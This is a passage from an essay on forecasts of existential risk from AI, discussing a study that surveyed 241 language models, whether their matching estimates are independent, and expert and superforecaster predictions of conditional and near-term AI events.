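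Many matching estimates would be impressive if people had reached them independently. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the extinction question from the 2023 survey. The median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of the models ranged from 3.5 to 15.8 percent, compared with 0 to 70 percent for the human researchers. The models named loss of control as the most likely cause in 88 percent of their answers and almost never chose malicious use.

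The 241 opinions are not independent, because the models learned from much the same text, including the published surveys, and their developers trained them in similar ways to give measured answers. Surveys, experts or forecasters came up in 18 percent of the models' explanations. Many models repeating a published estimate would not make it more reliable. Copying less easily explains why the estimate rose from 7 percent for the cheapest models to 13 percent for the most expensive ones, which tend to be more capable. Kauk suggests training models without the published estimates to see whether their answers persist.

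Human estimates are partly copied too, since researchers read each other's numbers. Forecasts are therefore more informative when they show what an estimate depends on. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave catastrophe a five times higher chance if progress is rapid than if it is slow, and many explained that fast progress leaves less time to adapt. Someone who doubts the experts' 10 percent estimate could still accept that comparison, which is directly relevant to deciding whether to slow AI progress.

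Forecasts of smaller events also help, because readers can check them against what happens. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that AI will cause an event that kills at least fifty people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70 percent, and the public only 35 percent. The same panel gave a one-in-four chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. The institute did not count this as restricting a release, because Anthropic had already released the models, but it suggests that the panel underestimated how quickly governments would act.
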